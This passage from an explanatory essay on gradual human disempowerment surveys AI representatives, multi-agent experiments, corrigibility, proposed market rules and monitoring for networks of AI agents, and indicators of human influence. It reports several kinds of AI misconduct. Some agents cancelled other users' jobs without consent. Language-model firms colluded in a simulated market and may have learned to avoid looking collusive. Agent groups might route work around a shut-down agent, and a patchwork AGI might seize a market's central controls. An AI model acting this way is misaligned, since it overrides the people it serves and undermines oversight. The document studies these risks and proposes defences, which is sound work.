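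The calculation treats everything that corporations and states gain as a loss for people, which is disputed. One reader of Kulveit's post asked why companies would act in ways that were catastrophic for their own shareholders. If shareholders and voters really direct corporations and states, much of the gain belongs to people, though not equally. Another reader expected AI representatives with shared values to coordinate much better than human negotiators do, which would reduce the companies' advantage.

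Kulveit's own remedy is a state whose aims include empowering its citizens. Greenblatt also supports democracy and redistribution, which narrows their dispute, but thinks that working on AI representatives now would achieve more.

### Unequal representatives

Unequal access to AI could also widen the gaps between people. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) distinguishes inequality in whether people have an agent, how good it is and how many they can run. It adds that people with access to a model may still lack a working agent, which also needs tools and the software around the model.

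Anthropic's *Project Deal* was a small test of what happens when the agents are unequal. For one week in December 2025, Claude agents bought and sold goods for 69 Anthropic employees, each with a budget of $100. Claude first interviewed the employees about what they wanted, and agents then negotiated for both buyer and seller. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* reports that stronger models got better prices and that people with weaker agents didn't notice they were losing out. The stakes were low, and a weaker agent might do better with a fixed price or good rules. But people who don't notice a loss have no reason to complain or look for a better agent.

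*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) discusses two remedies. Everyone could have a basic agent, or agents could carry credentials so that they dealt only with others of similar ability. The second seems hard to apply where it matters most, since a tenant can't choose a landlord by the quality of the landlord's AI. The paper also points out that online platforms already have tremendous power over their users, and that personal agents could greatly reduce it. Personal agents could therefore improve on the present and still leave people unequal.

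### Who pays, and who gives the orders

At $1 a day each, AI representatives for 8 billion people would cost about $2.9 trillion a year. People without wages couldn't pay, so governments or AI companies would probably have to. One critic of Greenblatt's proposal warned that whoever ran the system could take control of it. A government might do this by adopting a reasonable-sounding rule that every representative must put the law before its user, and then changing the law.

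The same critic thinks the timing works against ordinary people. While AI still needs skilled direction, large organisations with full-time experts will use it more effectively than a tired worker can. By the time AI is good enough that the user's skill doesn't matter, it will also be good enough to replace the worker. A reply in the same discussion is that the powerful aren't one group. Parties, companies and countries want different things, and some of them would defend a fair system because they feared what their rivals would do with an unfair one. This hope is reasonable in a country with several centres of power, but less so where a single party controls the courts and the computing power.

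Even a loyal representative might have little leverage. Suppose a warehouse worker has no savings, and robots do the job better. The representative can find benefits, challenge an unfair decision or organise a campaign, but it can't make an employer need the worker. A co-author of the gradual disempowerment paper, replying to comments on the essay by thezvi, compared such people to monkeys whose forest lies next to a growing city. Some have human advocates who sincerely try to help. But companies and the government keep bidding for the land or taxing it, until even monkeys with investments have to sell the forest, and then go broke paying rent.

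The comparison shows how an honest advocate can fail, but it assumes that none of the city's most powerful organisations act for monkeys. Greenblatt expects at least some people to keep control of such organisations. He also wants people to negotiate while they still have power. If the worker and millions of others used their votes and their ability to strike to secure a lasting share of AI companies' income, their representatives would later have something to defend. One of Kulveit's readers hoped that people might eventually be able to leave an unfair society for space colonies, which would give them bargaining power even without jobs. That would help only people who could leave before they ran out of money.

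### Advisers and the sources of people's wishes

An AI representative that faithfully serves its user's wishes may not protect someone whose wishes came from AI. Kulveit, who thinks culture largely determines what people want, calls this the weak point of almost all purely economic solutions. *Why You Don't Believe in Xhosa Prophecies* gives the large crosses on many Alpine summits as an example of a desire that comes from culture. Biology can explain why climbers want food and warmth, but not why people wanted the crosses.

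The prophecies in the title led many Xhosa people in southern Africa to kill their cattle in 1856 and 1857, and tens of thousands starved. An adviser that simply obeyed would have helped kill the cattle, while a better one would have warned that the prophecies were probably false. Greenblatt wants the second kind of adviser, which would point out mistakes and cases where someone might change their mind after more thought, unless the person asked it not to.

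This works best when the mistake is about facts. It is harder when people come to believe that AI deserves to inherit the world, because an adviser that argues against that belief is also influencing its user. *Who's in Charge?* distinguishes deferring to an AI, which may be harmless, from coming to see the world falsely or judge it by values that aren't one's own. A person can act sincerely on their own values and still be disempowered if their picture of the world is badly distorted.

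*AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) warns that people who let language models form their opinions may develop less coherent preferences, and cites evidence that conversations with AI can change how people intend to vote. Like Drexler, it recommends that an AI offer several options, and it adds that people should have to opt in to using the AI. These measures would leave more of the thinking to people, though the AI would still choose which options to offer.

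Davidson's story about customers who prefer flattering AI assumed that the AI was somewhat misaligned. He also considered a version in which developers know how to align AI but stop selling truthful AI because it makes them look bad. Companies might then deceive themselves too, and nobody would hear a warning. The few people who still wanted the truth could invest wisely and keep their share of the world's wealth, but that share might be less than 1%, and they could be outvoted on everything else. Davidson thinks this is unlikely, because AI has to be truthful about things people can check, and that truthfulness might extend to things they can't. Mandatory interoperability would also help, because a small firm could sell a truthful version of a model even if its developer didn't want to.

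### Separate agents and shared resources

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one agent that served a whole group of users with teams in which each user had their own agent. It tested up to five frontier models on 77 scenarios in four simulated settings. In these settings, researchers shared an overnight computing budget, programmers waited for their code to be tested and merged before a deadline, urgent patients needed places in a full clinic calendar, and groups ordered food or booked trips together. The users had different goals and couldn't all get what they wanted.

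Teams whose agents could message one another did worse than the single agent in every setting. These are the results for Claude Opus 5:

| Setting | Separate agents | One agent for everyone | What helped the separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget (share of best possible value) | 30% | 64% | An extra agent that led the team and ranked jobs by value |
| Code queue (share of best possible value) | 81% | 92% | A lead that announced the priorities and dropped the last job (97%) |
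| Clinic (urgent patient booked and displaced patient rebooked) | 71% | 84% | Stricter booking instructions (95%) |
| Group orders and bookings (one user's specific request honoured) | About half as often as the single agent | About twice as often as the teams | A block on paying before the agent had read its messages |

Many of the failures were ordinary. As the number of researchers grew from 4 to 16, the share of GPT-5.6 Sol agents that ever did anything fell from 82% to 25%. In group bookings, the paying agent had almost always been sent the user's request, but had it in view when paying in only 47–67% of runs. In the clinic, Opus 5 agents did better when they couldn't message each other, because they could still share notes on patients.

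This is good evidence that giving everyone a loyal agent doesn't automatically produce cooperation, but weaker evidence about the far more capable advisers Greenblatt and Davidson have in mind. Some of the gap probably comes from poor teamwork rather than competing users. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* reports that the best coding agents lose nearly half their capability when two of them work on the same task. The remedies also worked well, and Claude teams serving four or eight researchers beat the single agent when they had a lead that ranked jobs by value.

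The study measured how well groups used a shared resource, not how much influence each person kept. Some GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without their consent, and runs in which this happened usually scored higher. People whose jobs were cancelled would be unlikely to feel well represented. The remedies matter more to whether an aligned AI for each person would be enough, because most of them needed someone with the authority to appoint a lead or change the rules. Paliskara and colleagues warn that there may be no such person where agents from different owners meet. Kulveit argues for public institutions on the same basis.

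### What a shared agent would cost

One agent for everyone would avoid many of these failures, but its users would have less control. Someone would have to decide whose request came first, and a user who disagreed couldn't simply replace the agent. The users would also have to trust it with their private information. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* used the *Muses-Bench* benchmark to test models on handling conflicting instructions, protecting private information and scheduling meetings. The best model averaged 85.6%, but none scored above 64.8% on scheduling meetings. One model protected private information 99.6% of the time but scored only 60.1% for usefulness.

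A shared agent also applies one judgement to everyone, so a single mistake can harm every user. Separate agents don't necessarily avoid this, because many of them run on the same model. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, had 50 GPT agents choose between two roads. When they added one sentence warning that others might follow a routing tip, most of the agents took the same road, leaving the other nearly empty. The average journey rose from 64 to 95 minutes, although any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching. When 15 agents shared the roads with 5 people, the agents averaged 80 minutes and the people 44, so someone who delegated the choice to an AI would, on average, have arrived later than someone who didn't.

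Small differences between agents can help a group complete more jobs. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes groups of nine agents that could complete up to eight jobs. When OpenAI's Sol model ran every agent, groups completed 6.00 jobs on average. Giving each agent a different number raised the average to 7.25, while giving all nine the same number lowered it to 5.12. Real users would introduce some differences between their agents, but it is unclear whether these would be enough if every agent saw the same news and ran on the same model.

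### AI that accepts correction

A commenter on thezvi's essay argued that corrigible AI, which accepts correction and shutdown, would solve gradual disempowerment because it is more like an extension of its user than an independent agent. The commenter compared it to prosthetic legs rather than a servant who carries the user around, but admitted that nobody yet knows how to build such an AI.

Corrigibility would prevent one of the worst outcomes, in which people decide to change course and their AI systems refuse. Losses of influence would be easier to reverse, and owners could still spend the wealth that AI had earned for them. But a corrigible AI obeys whoever has the right to correct it. A dictator's AI would obey the dictator, and a ministry's AI would accept correction from the ministry but not from the citizens it refused to help.

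An owner who has an off switch may also lose too much by using it, as the company's board found in the 80,000 Hours story. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* warns that groups don't necessarily share their members' properties, so a group of agents might not be corrigible even if each member is. If one owner shuts down an agent in a supply network, for example, the other agents may send its work elsewhere. Corrigibility makes the modest version of the claim, that some humans stay in control, considerably more plausible, but it does much less for people who control no important AI system.

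### Where the two sides disagree

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an existential catastrophe. One commenter on thezvi's essay argued that humanity's potential would technically survive even if a single billionaire ruled the Earth and killed nearly everyone else. Another found this disgusting and thought it would be a terrible loss of human diversity and values. People who agree about what AI will do could therefore still disagree about whether it is enough for the powerful to have AI representatives.

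They also disagree about whether human control puts a team at a lasting disadvantage. Critics imagine two rival teams that each ask their AI for as much power as possible, but only one insists on staying in charge. They expect the other team to win. Defenders of the claim answer that an aligned AI can compete just as hard and let its owners decide later how to use what it gains, so the main disadvantage is a single delay while developers get alignment right. A team that loses 10% once keeps 90% of what it would have had, while one that loses 10% every year keeps only 12% after 20 years. Christiano and Critch disagreed about much the same disadvantage.

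The author who told the monkey story is mainly unsure whether collective problems get easier or harder to solve as everyone becomes smarter together. For example, several small states in an arms race might each have a brilliant AI diplomat. The diplomats might find a settlement people had missed, or they might race to make threats they could not withdraw. States with weaker diplomats might also refuse any complicated deal for fear that it would eventually leave them powerless.

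Experiments could help settle this. Kulveit thinks anyone who puts their hopes in AI representatives should be extremely curious about how AIs of unequal ability bargain. His group began to study this but had to cut the work to almost nothing because it couldn't pay for engineering and computing power.

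## Rules for markets and networks of AI agents

Naming a safety lead helped teams of agents with one owner, but when agents from different owners meet, nobody may have the authority to name one. Tomašev and colleagues propose that agents deal with one another in a market with enforceable rules. Their framework has four layers. Market design sets the terms on which agents trade. Baseline safety sets a standard that each agent must meet to enter and stay in the market, including resistance to manipulation and a reliable way to stop it. Monitoring is meant to catch problems that the rule-makers didn't anticipate. Outside regulation adds what software can't provide, such as courts, insurers and international agreements. They expect each layer to fail sometimes and rely on the others to catch what it misses.

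*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) makes similar proposals and compares them to road safety. Training an AI agent is like training a driver, but roads also need traffic lights, speed cameras and number plates, which work whoever is driving. Such rules suit a world of many developers because they apply to an agent no matter who built it.

### Gates to the outside world

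Insulation is meant to stop harm from spreading out of the market and attacks from getting in. Agents would get outside data through approved gateways instead of browsing freely, and a person would check their payments, messages and code before these took effect outside the market. Payment companies routinely use similar barriers to isolate the systems that hold card details, and some hospitals keep medical data on separate networks. Chan and colleagues suggest that websites could also give agents a separate channel. If a malicious prompt began spreading from agent to agent, a website could close that channel and keep serving people.

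A market completely sealed off from the outside world would be safe but almost useless, because customers want agents to book flights and move money. Each connection that lets agents do this can also let harm out, and people can't check every action. If agents requested a million outside actions a day and each took 30 seconds to review, the market would need more than 1,000 reviewers working eight-hour days. People who see almost nothing but harmless requests also tend to stop reading them.

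It is probably better to require human checks only for actions that are hard to reverse, and to make other actions easy to undo. For example, US law already lets people dispute fraudulent card charges. But owners would have less reason to prevent their agents' mistakes if undoing them were free, so Chan and colleagues suggest making owners pay part of the cost. Most agents in 2026 already work on the open internet, so controlling their access to banks and power companies is more realistic than isolating them from the internet.

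### Who answers for an agent

An owner has little reason to control an agent that nobody can trace. Tomašev and colleagues would give each agent an identifier that others can't forge, and a central directory would link it to the owner's verified legal identity. If an agent created another agent, both would have the same owner. The market would also keep a tamper-evident record of transactions and decisions. Each entry would contain a short code computed from the previous entry, so if someone changed an old entry, the codes after it would no longer match. Investigators could then trace a harm back through a long chain of agents. The record would show who did what, but a court would still have to decide who was at fault, so it would solve only part of the "problem of many hands". The codes also wouldn't reveal an entry that was false when it was written.

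Banks have long had to verify their customers' identities. Chan and colleagues point out that the public need not see an owner's name. A trusted intermediary could hold the name and disclose it in a legal case, which would partly protect whistleblowers and others with good reasons to stay anonymous.

Companies have done more to build identity than any other part of the framework. Under a standard called Web Bot Auth, an agent signs its requests to websites, which check the signature against a registered key. Visa and Mastercard both built tools for agents' payments on this standard (Digital Commerce 360, 2025). The payments company Block runs a full system of agent credentials in its daily operations, according to *AI Identity* (2026). But adoption was still patchy at the end of 2025. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 widely used agents and found that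 only ChatGPT Agent signed its web requests, and that 21 had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they were AI.

An identifier also doesn't prove that its user is an AI agent or that the agent has the abilities it advertises. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) notes that an ordinary script can use an agent's valid credentials. Operators write the "agent cards" that advertise their agents' abilities, and no outsider confirms them. ERC-8004 is a standard for public registries of agents on blockchains (shared ledgers that no single party controls). It has many registrations, but *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) reports that many are placeholders with no active agent behind them. The standard includes a registry for independent checks of agents' work, but *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) found no live version on the blockchains it studied.

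Some agents will never register. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes planting distinctive text where an unknown agent will read it, then having the company that supplies the agent search its records for that text. This works only if a company supplies the agent and keeps records, so it would miss someone running an open-weight model on their own computer.

### Deposits and circuit breakers

Knowing who owns an agent doesn't help much if the owner can't or won't pay for the damage. Tomašev and colleagues would therefore require a deposit before an agent takes on a high-stakes task. If an independent AI overseer found that the agent had acted maliciously or negligently, the deposit would go to the victim or an insurance pool. If *p* is the chance of catching a cheat, *D* the deposit and *G* the gain from cheating, the deposit deters an owner who cares only about money when

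*p* × *D* > *G*.

If cheating would earn $1,000 and overseers catch one cheat in five, the deposit has to be more than $5,000 to deter cheating. Honest owners would have to tie up the same amount, which favours the rich. Deposits are already common in flat rentals and building contracts. The AI judge is untested, and someone might manipulate it, whereas a tenant who disagrees with a landlord can go to court.

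Circuit breakers are meant for failures that spread faster than people can react, as in the 2010 flash crash. They might respond to a jump in transactions, a group of agents taking over most of the computing power, or a burst of newly created tools. The response could range from slowing a few agents to pausing all non-essential activity until someone explains the problem.

Stock exchanges have used circuit breakers for decades, with mixed results. In January 2016, China introduced one that paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. The rule closed the market on two of the first four trading days of the year, and regulators then suspended it. A common explanation is that traders rushed to sell before the halt. AI agents might do the same much faster, so gradually raising the cost of each transaction may be safer than suddenly stopping trade.

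Stopping an agent doesn't stop the tasks it has delegated to others. Tomašev and colleagues want the market to track these tasks so that an overseer can stop them too, and restart them safely after a false alarm. This partly addresses the worry that a network would route work around an agent its owner had shut down.

### A fee for filling a shared database

Some harms are too small and frequent to punish one by one. Suppose many agents search a shared database, and one of them fills it with summaries that mostly repeat what is already there. Everyone else's searches become slower and less accurate. Tomašev and colleagues propose a fee that depends on how closely each new entry resembles existing ones. This is a Pigouvian tax, a charge equal to the cost an action imposes on others.

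The following numbers are invented. An agent has 10,000 summaries, each 95% redundant, and storing one is worth 1 cent to it. A completely redundant entry costs all the other agents together 4 cents, and a partly redundant one costs them proportionately less:

cost to others = 4 cents × share that is redundant.

Each summary therefore costs the others 3.8 cents. Without a fee, the agent stores all 10,000 and gains $100, while the others lose $380. If the database charges a fee equal to the cost to others, storing everything would cost the agent $380 and gain it only $100, so it stores none. The agent would still store a new finding that is only 10% redundant, because the fee would be 0.4 cents. If one redundant summary were worth 5 cents to the agent, perhaps as a backup, the agent would pay the 3.8 cents and store it. This is also the right result, since the summary is worth more than the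 harm it does.

The cost is hard to determine, because a second laboratory's confirmation of a result looks redundant but may be very valuable, and an agent could reword old material until it looked new. Tomašev and colleagues accept that redundancy is sometimes useful and that each kind of database would need its own way of valuing information.

Another suggestion is a tiny tax on every interaction, modelled on proposed taxes on financial trades. At a tenth of a cent per message, an agent that made a million offers to wear down a seller would pay $1,000, while one that made 20 offers would pay 2 cents. The tax would also fall on useful work that needs many messages, including safety checks.

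### Liability and insurance for groups

Tomašev and colleagues draw on company law for a way to compensate victims even when every company involved took reasonable care. A court can hold a firm liable as a single body without deciding which employee made the mistake, and the law could treat a group of agents the same way. But agents that came together for one afternoon's work lack a firm's directors, registered address and bank account.

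The law would therefore have to specify who pays. One candidate is the company whose orchestrator assembled the group, because it chose the members and could include the risk in its price. Payment companies already face a version of this problem. The specification of AP2, a protocol for payments by agents, warns that existing systems leave it unclear who is liable when an agent makes a purchase.

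Insurance can compensate victims while fault is still in dispute. Insurers can also charge more for agents with weak controls, or refuse to cover them, which would keep them out of any market that required insurance. The main danger for insurers is a flaw that many agents share. An insurer that covers 10,000 agents, each with a 1% chance per year of causing a $100,000 loss, can expect to pay about $10 million a year. If all the agents run on the same model, a flaw in that model could cost the insurer $1 billion at once. An insurer could reduce this danger by charging more for agents that run on the most common models, which would also give owners a reason to choose others.

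### Spotting patchwork AGI from patterns of interaction

To look for patchwork AGI, monitors need a map of exchanges between agents, which the market's records would provide. Researchers already search maps of human social networks for groups that are growing closer. Tomašev and colleagues consider a sudden jump in problem-solving ability most worrying when the agents involved are also gathering resources and coordinating more.

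Suppose 40 agents in a market of 10,000 exchange 5% of their work with one another. Within a month, that figure rises to 60%, and their share of the market's computing power rises from 1% to 12%. Monitors would limit the group's resources while evaluators tested what it could do. If the results were alarming, the market could isolate the group or disable tools that let agents modify themselves. It could also permanently separate agents that run code from agents that hold data, and route any request between them through a slow, closely watched gateway.

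A map that records only links between pairs could miss important combinations. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that two agents can together reach a forbidden goal that neither can reach alone. It also examined real records of agents using several tools and found that 42.6% contained steps that depended on more than one input at once. A map of pairs can't represent these steps accurately, so monitors would also need to record which contributions an agent combined. Agents can also delete themselves, return as three copies or act through a proxy, which is rare in human networks, so detection depends on the identity system working.

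### Would safer agents lose business?

Safety checks take time and computing power, so careful agents may cost more. Suppose a careful agent charges $1.10 for a job, and a careless one charges $1.00 but causes an average loss of 30 cents. If the buyer bears that loss, the careless agent costs $1.30 on average, but a buyer who can't tell the two apart will still choose it for its lower price. Tomašev and colleagues hope safety certificates will solve this by letting careful agents charge more.

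Certificates can help when the loss falls on the buyer. If it falls on someone else, the careless agent is still 10 cents cheaper for the buyer, even if the certificate is accurate. A fee, a deposit or liability then has to make the buyer or the agent's owner pay the 30 cents. Otherwise the market has to exclude uncertified agents.

The certificates also have to be reliable. Chan and colleagues describe TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies but often didn't check them. A 2009 study found that sites certified by TRUSTe were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified sites. Staufer and colleagues found published safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four of the 30 agents they examined, so certifiers of agents would have little public information to start from.

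### Rules that agents learn to evade

The best experimental evidence for enforced rules comes from *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026). The researchers simulated a market in which two firms, each run by a language model, decided how much of each of two products to make. The firms could collude by taking one product each, which gave both a near-monopoly. The researchers tested six combinations of models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, with 90 runs under each set of rules.

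With no rules, the firms colluded severely in 50% of runs. Banning collusion in their instructions lowered this only to 44%. In the remaining runs, a separate program monitored the firms' output and punished signs of collusion under published rules. It started with warnings, then imposed fines of 35% to 100% of a round's profit, and could suspend a firm from the market. Severe collusion fell to 5.6% in these runs. The program issued 427 fines and only 12 suspensions.

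This is good evidence that a penalty works better than an instruction, but weaker evidence that customers benefited. The program penalised firms for specialising and for dominating a product, and the researchers used the same two signs to score collusion, so the firms may partly have learned to avoid looking collusive. Their total profits fell by only 16%, and the fines probably account for some of that drop. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues warn that agents may learn to exploit fixed thresholds.

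Tomašev and colleagues would keep thresholds secret and change them, as auditors do. But honest owners can't follow rules they don't know, and secrecy makes it easier for whoever runs the market to punish people unfairly. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000. That limit is public, but splitting a deposit to avoid the report is a crime. As a similar compromise, a market for agents could publish what it forbids, ban deliberate evasion and keep secret only how it chooses whom to inspect.

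### Who controls the market

Whoever controls a directory that can expel dangerous agents can also use it to expel the agents of rivals or critics. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people, or a patchwork AGI itself, might take over the market's central controls and disable them or use them as weapons. They recommend limits on how much computing power and influence any one group can gather, but they leave open how to keep the controllers honest.

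A few companies already have some of this power. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) found that when websites treat agents differently, they mostly deny them access, and that a few intermediaries enforce this for many sites. Payment Expert (2025) describes Visa and Google as placing themselves at the centre of AI payments. Signed requests could help smaller operators by letting them prove their identity without owning a block of internet addresses, but whoever keeps the register of approved keys would gain power over those operators.

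In *AgentCity*, Ruan and Zhang (2026) propose dividing this power as constitutions do. Agents would propose and vote on the rules for particular tasks, but couldn't change the constitution or how the system evaluated them. Ordinary software would carry out the rules on a public blockchain, where anyone could read them. People would settle disputes and penalise the owners of agents that broke the rules. Each dispute would go to a panel of at least five people, who would post their own deposits and couldn't judge cases involving their own agents.

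The design makes it harder for one party to write a rule, apply it and judge the result. Ruan and Zhang argue that the whole system will serve society if each agent answers to its owner and most owners are reasonable. The pricing algorithms that raised prices for drivers are a counterexample, because their owners had no reason to complain. The design also depends on the trustworthiness of four official agents, which register members and turn decisions into code. At its default settings, the system would take in $51,000 a month and pay out $98,700, so people would have to adjust the settings to keep it solvent.

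The design is also untested beyond five-agent pilot studies, though Ruan and Zhang plan simulations with up to 1,000 agents. Ruan has an interest in whether it works, because he works for the NetX Foundation, and his longer paper, *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026), builds a similar design around that foundation's own blockchain and token.

### Layers that fail together

The four layers, like the AI critics Drexler proposes, add little protection if they share the same blind spots. Nearly all the agents Staufer and colleagues examined relied on three model families (GPT, Claude and Gemini), so the monitors and judges could easily share the weaknesses of the agents they watch. Ruan and Zhang acknowledge this problem in their design and recommend using models from several companies.

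Using different models wouldn't be enough, because the layers also share information. Deposits, insurance, liability and the search for patchwork AGI all depend on the identity directory and the transaction record. If someone used a stolen identifier, the market would seize the wrong owner's deposit, the insurer would raise the wrong premium and a court might blame the wrong company. The directory and the record therefore need the strongest protection, including copies held by separate organisations. *Airlock* (2026) does part of this by anchoring its log of an agent's actions in a ledger outside the user's device. Some protections should also work without either system, such as a bank's own daily limit on how much money can leave an account.

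### Which mechanisms have a record

| Mechanism | Record in finance, law or business | Evidence with AI agents by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gated connections | Routine for card and medical data | Working systems for individual agents |
| Identity tied to an owner | Long-standing rules for bank customers | In use for web requests and payments, with patchy adoption |
| Logged penalties for collusion | Competition law | Large effect in one simulated market with two firms |
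| Deposits | Common in contracts and rentals | Designs with AI judges, but no results from *AgentCity* |
| Circuit breakers | Decades of use on stock exchanges, with mixed results | Early work on protocols |
| Fees for harm to others | Pollution taxes and congestion charges | A worked proposal for shared databases |
| Group liability and pooled insurance | Company law and motor insurance | Proposals |
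| Detecting patchwork AGI | None, though the methods come from the study of social networks | Proposals |

Mechanisms that have worked well elsewhere are worth trying first, but they may not work among AI agents. Agents can copy themselves, unlike bank customers, and courts have had far less time to work out what an agent is than the centuries they have spent on companies. Identity checks, spending limits and reversible payments are the easiest to start with, because a single bank or website can adopt them without waiting for the market to agree.

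### Harms that the market permits

Nearly all these rules target agents that cheat, collude, crash a market or gather too much power. A ministry could replace its officials with certified, insured and traceable agents without breaking any of the rules. Chan and colleagues deliberately leave out diffuse effects such as widespread unemployment.

The infrastructure could still make such changes easier to see. Chan and colleagues suggest that if agents used separate channels, economists could study how the agents' transactions affect the wider economy. A ministry's records could also show how many of its decisions people made and how often they overruled an agent.

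## Measuring how much influence people keep

A ministry's records might show that its officials almost never overrule an AI agent. That could mean nobody is checking the agent, or that the agent is nearly always right. To tell which, we need to know what it means for a person to influence a decision.

### Authority, effect and reversal

Suppose an official in a housing office handles 200 applications for rent support a day. An AI system recommends an answer to each one, and she approves them all. She has complete formal authority, because no decision takes effect without her signature. Her actual effect on outcomes is the difference she makes compared with a machine that signs everything. If she would reject a bad recommendation, she makes a difference even if she hasn't received one yet. But her approval rate would also be 100% if she were willing to sign bad recommendations, in which case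 she would make no difference.

Whether an official can reverse a decision is a separate question. If a tenant appeals a refusal and she agrees it was wrong, she can correct it only if the law lets her reopen the case and someone in the office can still judge an application without the system. Even then, the correction may not help if the tenant has already lost the flat.

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They exclude goals that are "a foregone conclusion", so the official isn't in control just because she wants whatever the system was going to do anyway. In their account, control has four requirements:

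- She must be able to set goals and change them, which she can't do if the ministry has fixed what the system aims for.
- She needs a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting. If all she sees is the system's own summary, she can't sense its mistakes.
- She needs enough capacity to deal with whatever goes wrong. At 200 applications in an eight-hour day, she has 144 seconds for each.
- The goals of the parts must fit the goal of the whole. An office that pays her for speed gives her a reason not to look.

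She could lose control through any of these without the AI gaining it or wanting it.

How much control people keep also depends on whose control is measured and at what level. An official may have lost control of individual cases while parliament gained control of the rules, because the AI system applies a new rule the next morning. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* puts human influence on a scale from 0 to 1 but doesn't specify how it is divided among people. A national average could stay the same even if a few ministers gained the influence that millions of tenants lost.

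### Testing for rubber stamps

*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, an online post, suggests testing an overseer's actual effect directly by sending her cases she ought to flag and seeing whether she does. An evaluator might plant 20 wrong recommendations among a month's 4,000 applications. If the overseer catches 18, her review is preventing errors. If she catches none, it probably isn't, although with a sample of only 20 she might still catch up to about 14% of such errors.

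The post also criticises measures that only count how much people use AI. If everyone uses AI to write code, they may be getting more of what they want. The post recommends interviewing users and asking how well they can predict what a system will do.

A commenter replied that planted errors mostly reveal the failures that testers expect. An official could flag all 20 cases and her managers could still do nothing, perhaps because admitting the mistake would make the office liable. Evaluators should follow each flagged case until someone corrects it. They should also repeat the test. According to EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026), Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue that constant requests for approval can dull people's attention and long use of automation can erode the skills they need to supervise it.

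### Indicators for the economy

Researchers can't test a whole society by planting errors in it, so Kulveit and colleagues propose indicators of people's influence over the economy, culture and the state. The most familiar is labour's share of income, which reflects how much people's spending power depends on companies needing their work. This share can fall without people losing power. Suppose it drops from $60 to $30 of every $100 the economy produces, but voters tax owners an extra $40 and decide how to spend it. The share can also stay high while people lose influence, for example if companies keep paying staff to approve whatever AI recommends.

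Kulveit and colleagues would also measure AI's share of economic output, to show how much production no longer needs people. Falling prices make this share misleading. If people used to do a translation job for $1 billion and AI now does all of it for $10 million, AI has taken over the entire job, but its output is worth only 1% as much as theirs was.

The share of major company decisions that AI guides and the amount of money AI spends without supervision come closer to measuring its actual effect. The first measure needs a definition of "guides", though, because a board that picks one of three AI-written plans will probably record the decision as its own.

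*The Agentic Economy* (2026) concludes that no single indicator can capture AI's economic role, because the data on investment, company adoption, robots, electricity and jobs come from separate kinds of statistics. Even together, these would mostly measure how much AI there is rather than how much of it people direct.

### Indicators for culture and the state

For culture, Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how much widely consumed content comes mainly from AI. This measure can overstate or understate AI's influence. A campaigner may use AI to illustrate an argument entirely her own, while a human performer may film whatever a recommendation algorithm promotes.

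*Memetic Capture* (2026) tries to deal with this by proposing an index with four parts:

index = *w*₁ × production + *w*₂ × selection + *w*₃ × participation + *w*₄ × diversity.

Production is the share of popular works that people mainly created, and selection is people's share of the decisions about what to distribute. Participation reflects how much people interact with one another rather than with AI. Diversity compares the variety of AI-made and AI-selected culture with the variety of the country's human culture. The weights add up to 1, and each country chooses them to suit its priorities.

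The choice of weights can determine the result. Suppose production falls from 0.8 to 0.5 and diversity rises from 0.6 to 0.9, while selection stays at 0.4 and participation at 0.8. With equal weights, the index is 0.65 before and after. A government that gave production a weight of 0.1 and the other parts 0.3 each could announce an improvement from 0.62 to 0.68. Publishing the four parts separately would make the fall in production harder to hide.

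For the state, Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's role in policymaking and legal processes, and how complex laws have become. Complexity may be a poor sign that people no longer understand the rules they live under, because most people couldn't follow tax law before AI either, and a good AI adviser might explain a long law better than anyone explained shorter laws before. Measuring whether elections still change what a government does would be more direct. But this would miss a loss of influence if AI had shaped what voters wanted, because voters and government would then agree.

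Comparing countries adds the problem of missing data. *AI amplified democratic backsliding* describes an index of AI-related risks to democracy that counts an indicator only where a country has data for it. This avoids penalizing poor countries for weak statistics, but it could reward secrecy. A country that scores 80, 80 and 20 on three safeguards averages 60, but it could raise its average to 80 by no longer publishing the data behind its lowest score.

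### The Gradual Disempowerment Index

In an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in August 2025, David Duvenaud, a co-author of the gradual disempowerment paper, described a project called the Gradual Disempowerment Index. Kulveit, Deger Turan and others were trying to turn the paper's claims into questions precise enough for experts and skilled forecasters to answer with probabilities. Critics could then disagree by giving a probability instead of writing their own paper.

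The project does not appear to have published an index yet. Turan is chief executive of the forecasting platform Metaculus. In July 2026 Metaculus listed three indexes, on the spread of AI, readiness for AGI in 2030 and threats to American democracy. Its closest related work is a set of forecasts on automation and jobs. Frazier and Turan (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, discuss the Metaculus forecast that overall employment may fall by 2035, which differs sharply from official US projections. A separate website, *Tracking AI Influence*, is meant to collect indicators of AI's role in important parts of society.

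Duvenaud's attempt at an indicator shows why progress is slow. He suggested watching for a steep fall in sexually transmitted diseases, which might mean that people had withdrawn into virtual reality. It might also mean that medicine had improved, or that people had found better kinds of relationships. He compares the general problem to a turkey that a farmer feeds every day. Each meal is evidence both that the farmer cares about the turkey and that the farmer is fattening it up.

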